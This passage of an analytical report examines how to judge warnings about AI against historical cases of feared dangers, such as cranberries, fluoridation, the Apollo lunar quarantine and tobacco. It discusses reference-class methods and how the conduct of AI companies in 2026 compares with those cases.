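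The 32 unsettled cases also lower the figure, because the total of 88 includes them. Scientists can settle a case more easily by finding harm than by establishing safety, since one good study can reveal a danger, while confidence that there is none takes many studies that find nothing. Hansen and Tickner noted that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in people. Some of the 32 now look more like false alarms. For example, a 2024 review for the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer, even among people who had used them for ten years or more.

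The table shows how much the share of false alarms depends on which cases count. The last three rows include only real dangers and false alarms.

| Rule | False alarms | Total | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all 88 accusations | 4 | 88 | 5 percent |
| Count only the 28 real dangers and the 4 false positives | 4 | 32 | 13 percent |
| Also count all 11 unregulated alarms as false | 15 | 43 | 35 percent |
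| Also count half of the 28 real dangers as false | 29 | 43 | 67 percent |

The third row goes too far, because some unregulated alarms were true. One of the 11 concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured thousands of women. The fourth row only illustrates how much Cox's objection could matter. None of the four percentages is the rate of false alarms among all warnings, because every case still comes from a list of accusations.

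### How the same alarm can be false and not false

Hansen and Tickner credit seven of the 88 accusations at least partly to Mazur's book, and they rejected all seven. One was the cranberry scare of November 1959. Just before Thanksgiving, the American health secretary announced that some cranberry products contained a weedkiller that caused cancer in laboratory rodents. Schools threw their cranberries away. According to ACSH, a person would have had to eat 15,000 pounds of cranberries every day for several years to get an equivalent dose.

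Mazur called the cranberry alarm false, while Hansen and Tickner put it among the unsettled cases. Both verdicts can be reasonable, because Mazur asked what scientists had come to believe about the danger, while Hansen and Tickner wanted high confidence that there was none. If most scientists think a danger is negligible but nobody has studied it enough to be sure, the alarm can be false by his standard and unsettled by theirs.

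A count of regulatory false positives, or needless regulations, can leave out an alarm that was clearly false. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, and 10 of the 12 researchers who wrote the article that started the scare withdrew their support for its interpretation. The scare was not a regulatory false positive, because health agencies went on recommending the vaccine. But many British parents refused it, so such a count also misses some of the harm that false alarms do.

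Wildavsky disagreed with Hansen and Tickner about acid rain less over the evidence than over how serious a danger must be to count as real. Wildavsky thought acid rain was no significant danger except in a few places, such as some high-altitude forests. Hansen and Tickner called it a real danger because it had damaged high-altitude forests. Wildavsky compared the harm with what campaigners had claimed, whereas any harm was enough for Hansen and Tickner. People judging today's warnings about AI may face the same choice. If an AI system someday kills a thousand people, some will say the warnings of extinction were right and others will say they were wildly exaggerated.

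### What the counts leave out about makers

Mazur looked at where each alarm came from, what biases its promoters had and how the press covered it. Hansen and colleagues looked at what regulators suspected and did. These researchers' counts are some evidence of how often feared dangers are real. But none of them chose cases by what the makers believed, so the counts can't show how often people proceed with work they think is dangerous. The counts also give no separate rate for makers' warnings about their own products, the kind Dario Amodei gives.

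The counts are also poor evidence of how often makers abandon their work. Most of the alarms concerned products already on sale or in use, so the counts would rarely include abandoned work.

The editors of the European Environment Agency's second volume nevertheless wrote that "irresponsible corporations" had caused most of the harms in its historical chapters. They had chosen the topics with advice from scientists, including members of the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy concerned with occupational and environmental health. Nearly all the chapters on health hazards were about warnings that people had ignored. The chapters may well show that those companies behaved badly, but they don't show how companies usually behave.

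The outcome of a case is a poor guide to what the people involved believed. *Why Do We Worry about Trace Poisons?* (Mazur, 1996) describes early X-ray workers who tested their machines on their own hands every morning. They thought radiation was safe as long as it didn't burn the skin, and over the years they received massive doses. Someone who knew only that the work had killed people might assume the workers had knowingly risked their lives.

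People can also take large risks that turn out well. In 1945 the United States Public Health Service began adding fluoride to the water of two cities, to compare their tooth decay rates with those of other cities over ten years. A group of dentists in Wisconsin saw promising early results and urged the whole country to start at once. By 1951 the service had given in, and the main medical and dental associations were recommending fluoride to every community.

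Fluoride is poisonous in large doses, and the evidence that small ones were safe came mostly from crude comparisons between towns. Mazur called the promoters of fluoridation reckless by modern standards, though he thought the case for safety was stronger by the 1990s. They presumably believed fluoridation was safe, so they are not an example of people proceeding with work they feared. But someone who knew only the outcome would not know how little evidence they had when they started.

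## How to choose cases more fairly

Existing counts of true and false alarms disagree partly because the people who made them collected different kinds of cases. Forecasting researchers have tested two ways of choosing and using past cases, and both beat the judgment of experts working without a method. These tests did not involve AI developers, but they suggest rules for a fairer comparison.

### Structured analogies

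People who look for a comparison often stop at the first one that suits them. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, its officials compared the site only with Milford Haven, a port in Wales. Two analysts pointed out in 1986 that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. Ten years later a supertanker ran aground there and spilled about 70,000 tonnes of oil.

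Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, use this example to argue for a stricter method:

1. An organizer writes a short, neutral description of the situation and lists its possible outcomes.
2. The organizer recruits experts, preferably at least five, who are likely to know of similar situations.
3. Each expert describes as many similar cases as possible.
4. The expert lists how each case resembles the new situation and how it differs, rates the similarity from 0 to 10, and matches the way the case ended to an outcome on the list.
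5. The organizer works out the forecast by a fixed rule, such as taking the outcome of the case with the highest rating.

They tried this on eight real conflicts, disguising them where necessary. In one, a country threatened to bomb its upstream neighbor's new dam, and the experts had to predict whether the neighbor would release more water. Others involved a nurses' pay dispute and a hostile takeover. Experts who relied on their own judgment were right 32 percent of the time, hardly better than the 28 percent expected from guessing. Those who used structured analogies were right 46 percent of the time and did better in seven of the eight conflicts.

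Experts who thought of at least two cases were right 56 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for those who thought of one. The figure rose to 60 percent for those who also had direct experience of the closest case, though that rests on only 23 forecasts. Long experience in managing conflicts didn't help. Using the fixed rule helped because experts sometimes made forecasts that contradicted the cases they had just listed. In the 22 forecasts where this happened, the experts were right 25 percent of the time, while the rule would have been right 45 percent of the time.

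The test covered only eight conflicts, and Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the two methods at random. They also grouped experts who could think of no similar case with those who used their own judgment. This probably didn't create the advantage, because the experts without a similar case did slightly better than the others in that group.

The method has a more serious weakness for judging AI developers, because the cases still come from memory. An expert who remembers tobacco more easily than an abandoned experiment will list tobacco, and rating similarity carefully won't add the experiment to the list.

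### Similarity weighting

Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, started with a broad group of past cases instead of the few that come to mind. In a study of private-equity investments, this method worked better than using a few familiar deals. In a second study, it forecast film revenue more accurately than the usual statistical models.

Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke (2013), in *Deciding How to Decide*, explain how the film forecasts worked. Ordinary moviegoers read a short summary of each of 19 new films and rated its similarity to earlier ones. The forecast was an average of the earlier films' revenues that gave more weight to the more similar films:

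forecast = sum of (similarity × revenue) / sum of similarities

Suppose three earlier films made $100 million, $40 million and $10 million, and moviegoers gave them similarity ratings of 6, 3 and 1. Weighting each film's revenue by its rating gives a forecast of (600 + 120 + 10) / 10, or $73 million, whereas a plain average would give $50 million. On average, the real forecasts were twice as accurate as those based on expert opinion and standard statistics.

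Lovallo said in McKinsey's *How to take the 'outside view'* that the researchers had compared each film with 40 others, chosen by genre, actors and story. He offered the method to the head of a film studio, who normally compared a new film with one or at most two earlier films. The studio head turned down even a free trial, saying he didn't want evidence that he should have chosen differently.

Using more cases may not always help, since a large collection of badly matched cases could be worse than one good match. Green and Armstrong tried four ways of combining all the cases their experts had listed, and accuracy fell from 46 percent to about 40 percent. This may be because the experts had thought of only about two cases each, so the second was often a poor match. The film researchers, by contrast, had a rule for finding dozens of reasonable matches.

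Lovallo also recommends that everyone involved, including the final decision-maker, agree on the cases before seeing what they imply. Otherwise people who dislike the answer can change the cases. This advice would be useful in arguments about AI, where both sides usually know how a case ended before they cite it.

A broad group of cases can be collected quickly. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes how Kalev Sepp, a former US special forces officer, compiled 53 past counterinsurgency campaigns in little more than 36 hours to help improve American strategy in Iraq. Finding technologies that people feared and abandoned would take much longer, because nobody keeps a list of them.

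### A procedure for judging AI developers

The tested methods can't simply be copied, because a film's revenue is on record and a chemist's private fears usually aren't. But a researcher who wanted to judge AI developers by past cases could adapt them as follows:

1. Write down the question before looking for cases. "How often do people proceed with work they think is dangerous?" and "How often are they right about the danger?" need separate answers.
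2. Admit a case only if evidence from the time shows that the people in charge of the work believed in the danger. Decide in advance how strong that belief must be.
3. Search as hard for people who stopped as for people who proceeded.
4. Record the outcome last, and if possible have someone else do it.
5. If the evidence doesn't settle whether the danger was real, mark the case as open and leave it out of the share of fears that proved right.

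The second and third steps are the hardest because most of the easily found evidence comes from lawsuits and disasters. A researcher could reduce this bias by starting with records that are kept regardless of the outcome, such as the minutes of laboratory safety committees. For the fourth step, a colleague could remove the outcome from each file before anyone judges what the makers believed, to limit the influence of hindsight.

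### The quarantine for Moon germs

NASA's quarantine of the first astronauts to return from the Moon is a good test of this procedure. Officials took the danger of lunar microbes seriously enough to spend millions of dollars on containment, the containment leaked, and the danger turned out not to exist.

In 1960 a board of the National Academy of Sciences warned that life was possible on other worlds and that samples from the Moon might contaminate the Earth. The astronomer Carl Sagan gave a similar warning in 1962. Carter (2001) reports in *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs* that NASA paid little attention until a senator asked about the risk at a budget hearing in 1963. At a 1964 conference, scientists and officials concluded that they couldn't rule out life on the Moon. They feared that lunar microbes might kill life on Earth or take over like crabgrass in a lawn.

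NASA's engineers argued that anything near the Moon's surface must be sterile. The Public Health Service was not convinced and threatened to refuse the astronauts entry to the United States. NASA agreed to build a laboratory in Houston where it could isolate the astronauts and test the rocks on animals and plants. In March 1966 George Mueller, who ran NASA's human spaceflight program, told Congress that the chance of bringing back anything deadly was "one in a hundred million". At a later hearing he said it was one in a billion, and Carter gives no reason for the change.

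The laboratory performed badly in rehearsals. In December 1968 inspectors found 140 faults. During a rehearsal the following March, every section had at least one leak. David Sencer, who chaired the committee of government agencies overseeing the quarantine, told NASA that they could not certify the building without drastic changes. Someone suggested testing it with the microbe that causes Q fever, which is rarely fatal, but NASA objected and the committee advised against the test. According to the National Academies' *A History of the Lunar Receiving Laboratory*, technical staff thought a June rehearsal went as badly as the March one, but the acting director called it a success.

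The quarantine was even weaker on the journey home. NASA had planned to lift the unopened capsule onto a ship, but no American aircraft carrier had a crane rated to do this in high seas with the astronauts inside, so the astronauts would have to open the hatch in the Pacific. The capsule would also release air on its way down, and NASA rejected a 30-pound filter because of its weight. Wolf Vishniac, a biologist on the oversight committee, said that releasing the air and opening the hatch made the rest of the quarantine pointless.

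Apollo 11 landed in the ocean on July 24, 1969. The astronauts put on isolation suits before they climbed out but later found seawater in the suits, which had probably leaked. They spent the rest of their three-week quarantine in a converted trailer and then in the laboratory. Time reported ten contamination alarms there, most of them false, and a leak that exposed four technicians to lunar dust. Carter counts six laboratory workers who had to join the quarantine. The historian Dagomar Degroot, in a 2023 study described in Deccan Herald, puts the number exposed at 24.

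Under the rules, saving a life took priority over keeping the quarantine. An astronaut whose illness was too serious for the laboratory to treat would have gone to a hospital, even though a serious illness was the most likely sign of a dangerous lunar microbe. After Apollo 12, a torn glove exposed 11 people, and some others avoided quarantine by leaving before the guards arrived.

None of the tests found anything harmful, and NASA stopped quarantining astronauts after Apollo 14. The fear counts as a false alarm rather than an averted danger, because the precautions were too leaky to explain why nothing happened. Degroot concluded that the quarantine looked like a success "only because it was not needed".

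It is harder to say whether the people in charge believed in the danger. Christopher Kraft, who led NASA's flight controllers, later called the quarantine "stupid, disgusting and politically mandatory", and the laboratory's first permanent manager thought it was a waste of time. But Degroot found that NASA officials knew there was a small chance that lunar microbes would cause a catastrophe, and that the quarantine would probably fail to stop them, yet assured the public that it would work. Belief in the danger varied across NASA, as it may across a large AI company.

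The NASA case is also a rare example of officials hiding weaknesses in their precautions against a danger that turned out not to exist. NASA's records went to the National Archives, whereas a private company's records of a similar episode would probably have disappeared.

### Applying the procedure

The table applies the procedure to the Moon and to four cases from earlier in the report. Leaded gasoline has two rows because its makers' beliefs about the additive and about exhaust fumes have to be judged separately.

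| Feared danger | What the people in charge believed | Admit it? | What they did | Was the danger real? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes causing cancer | Real, according to company papers and a court | Yes | Proceeded | Yes |
| Lead additive poisoning workers | Real | Yes | Paused, then proceeded | Yes |
| Lead in exhaust harming the public | In dispute | No | Proceeded | Yes |
| The Large Hadron Collider destroying the Earth | Negligible | No | Proceeded | No |
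| Recombinant DNA causing an epidemic | Possible | Yes | Paused, then proceeded with precautions | No |
| Moon germs | Divided, from absurd to possible | Borderline | Proceeded with leaky precautions | No |

The procedure removes lead in exhaust and the collider, each a favorite example of one side, because there is no good evidence that the makers shared the fear in either case.

Removing these two rows leaves the share of real dangers at one half. Small changes to the rule about belief affect that share much more.

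| Which dangers count | Number | Number that were real |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 6 | 3 (50 percent) |
| People in charge thought the danger at least possible | 4 | 2 (50 percent) |
| The same, without the Moon because NASA was divided | 3 | 2 (67 percent) |
| People in charge thought the danger definitely real | 2 | 2 (100 percent) |
| People in charge thought a worldwide catastrophe possible | 2 | 0 |

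Someone could use the same six rows to argue that makers' fears are always right or always wrong, so researchers should choose the rule for selecting cases before they record the outcomes. The two dangers that makers were sure were real were poisons that doctors could already study in sick people. The two possible worldwide catastrophes were guesses about things that had never happened, so they are more like the fear of an AI catastrophe. But several heads of AI companies put the chance of catastrophe near 10 percent, and as far as the record shows, nobody in charge of either earlier project gave an estimate close to that.

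The share of makers who went ahead depends on which cases are counted and when. In all four admitted cases, the makers eventually went ahead. Adding Paul Berg, who gave up his tumor virus experiment in 1971, and Kate Adamala, who gave up her work toward a mirror cell, lowers the share from 100 percent to 67 percent. Also counting the recombinant DNA researchers as they stood in the fall of 1974, during their moratorium, lowers it to 50 percent. Adamala's decision belongs in this count even though it is not yet known whether the danger from mirror bacteria is real, but her case should be left out of any count of which dangers were real.

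These percentages only illustrate the method. All six dangers were included because they were already well known, so the procedure corrected only some of the list's original bias. The sample is also very small. Even if the four admitted dangers had been a random sample, finding that two were real would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7 to 93 percent. Estimating the share to within 10 percentage points would take about 100 cases, and there may not be that many well-documented cases of makers who feared their own work.

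### Disputes about which cases are similar

Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo called predicting an outcome from statistics on similar cases the "outside view", and predicting it from the case's own details the "inside view". Kahneman once worked with a small team on a new school curriculum. The members guessed that their proposal would take 18 to 30 months, but the project took eight years. After making that guess, one of them recalled that about 40 percent of similar teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years.

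It was clear which projects were similar to that one, but much less clear which technologies are similar to AI. Hatz notes that researchers compare AI with nuclear power, the internet and aviation, among other technologies. Nuclear models seem to dominate proposals about global catastrophe, while the European Union's AI law borrows from product safety rules.

*The Outside View's Domain*, an online essay, uses an imaginary dialogue to mock careless comparisons. Plato argues that since waking comes from sleeping, life must come from death. When the other speaker objects that these are different things, Plato replies that research has shown the outside view predicts better, so pointing out differences is just a way to avoid an unwelcome conclusion. But research on software projects doesn't show that sleep is a good guide to death.

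Lovallo thinks a useful comparison almost always exists. His example is EMI, a music company that started selling medical scanners in the 1970s and lost money on them. The scanner was new, but EMI could have looked at earlier advances in medical devices and at other companies that had entered fields where they had no experience. This argument is convincing for businesses, because companies often enter new markets, but less so for a machine much smarter than people. Nobody has built one, and its most important feature may be one that no earlier technology had.

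People who disagree about the right reference class can calculate the rate for each class and publish all the results. If the rates are similar, the dispute hardly matters. If they are far apart, the people arguing should say so, since a single percentage would hide the disagreement.

They should also treat the rate at which past fears proved right as a starting point and adjust it for evidence about AI itself, rather than citing only past cases. Suppose 5 percent of comparable fears were right, which is odds of 1 to 19. If new experiments gave results four times as likely when the danger is real as when it is not, the odds would become 4 to 19, a probability of about 17 percent.

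### When the possible loss is extreme

A low rate of true warnings doesn't prove that people can ignore the next one. A precaution is worth its cost if

chance of harm × size of harm × share of the risk it removes > cost of the precaution

In 1965 the Public Health Service's representative estimated that the lunar quarantine could cost as much as $50 million, and thought it was worth it. If lunar microbes would have killed all of the roughly 3.4 billion people then alive, Mueller's first estimate of one in a hundred million amounts to 34 expected deaths. A perfect quarantine would have cost about $1.5 million per expected death prevented. If the quarantine removed only a tenth of the risk, which may be generous given how badly it leaked, the figure rises to about $15 million, or about $150 million with Mueller's second estimate of one in a billion.

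A small chance of killing everyone was worth guarding against, but the quarantine may have been a poor use of money because it didn't work well. A 30-pound filter might have done more good than some of the equipment in Houston.

The chances under discussion are much larger with AI. If only one in 20 fears like Dario Amodei's proved right, and his coming true would mean human extinction, the expected loss would be about 400 million lives. But this figure doesn't show how much of the risk a particular precaution, such as a pause, would remove, or what people would lose by waiting for new medicines. Sceptics can fairly object that anyone can invent an enormous disaster and demand precautions against it. The best reply is evidence about how the disaster could happen, because an expected death toll is only as reliable as the probability used to calculate it.

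### AI developers and tobacco companies in 2026

The tobacco comparison can be tested in a similar way, by comparing what the two industries did on particular points.

Tobacco companies and AI developers differ most in what they told the public. The tobacco companies denied the danger of smoking for decades, whereas in 2026 Amodei was still publicly repeating his estimate of a 25 percent chance of catastrophe from AI and calling for a slowdown.

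AI companies have also sometimes held back a product. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organizations because of what it described as a leap in hacking ability. The organizations were to use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Anthropic's warning was therefore at least partly justified.

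The restraint lasted only until June 9, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to the company's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's conduct looks more like that of the recombinant DNA researchers, who paused and then proceeded with precautions, than that of the tobacco companies. But the researchers' rules came from a public agency that paid for most of their work, whereas Anthropic designed its own safeguards.

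Both industries have discussed a common response to the danger. The tobacco executives did so privately and settled on calling for more research. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI publicly proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

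OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also thought limiting perplexity would push companies toward more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which can make a model more capable in ways that perplexity doesn't capture.

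These objections are reasonable, since a limit that companies can easily get around would protect people less than it appears to. But an industry can also argue about measurements for years while it carries on as before, as the tobacco companies did successfully. One way to tell sincere objections from stalling is to see whether the companies accept a better measure once somebody proposes one, and whether any of them ever stops at a limit.

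Critics such as Yann LeCun and Nicolas Kayser-Bril think the warnings are self-serving, either as a way to get competitors regulated or as a distraction from present harms. A restricted release can also be good publicity, because customers take it as a sign that the product is extraordinarily powerful.

These critics are right that a warning can be profitable, so the best evidence of sincerity is a warning that hurts the company's own business. Anthropic presumably lost some sales by restricting Mythos Preview, though it also gained attention and kept some important users. A strict limit on capability would hold back the leading companies first, so it is hard to explain as a plot against smaller ones. LeCun's suspicion fits expensive safety tests better, because rich companies could pay for them more easily. A danger can still be real when a company exaggerates it for profit.

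The comparison is also uneven, because historians have read the tobacco companies' private papers, while nobody outside the AI companies has read most of those companies' papers. In their "Frank Statement" of 1954, cigarette makers promised to cooperate closely with public health officials and to help pay for research. A reader who saw only that statement might have thought the tobacco companies were behaving responsibly.
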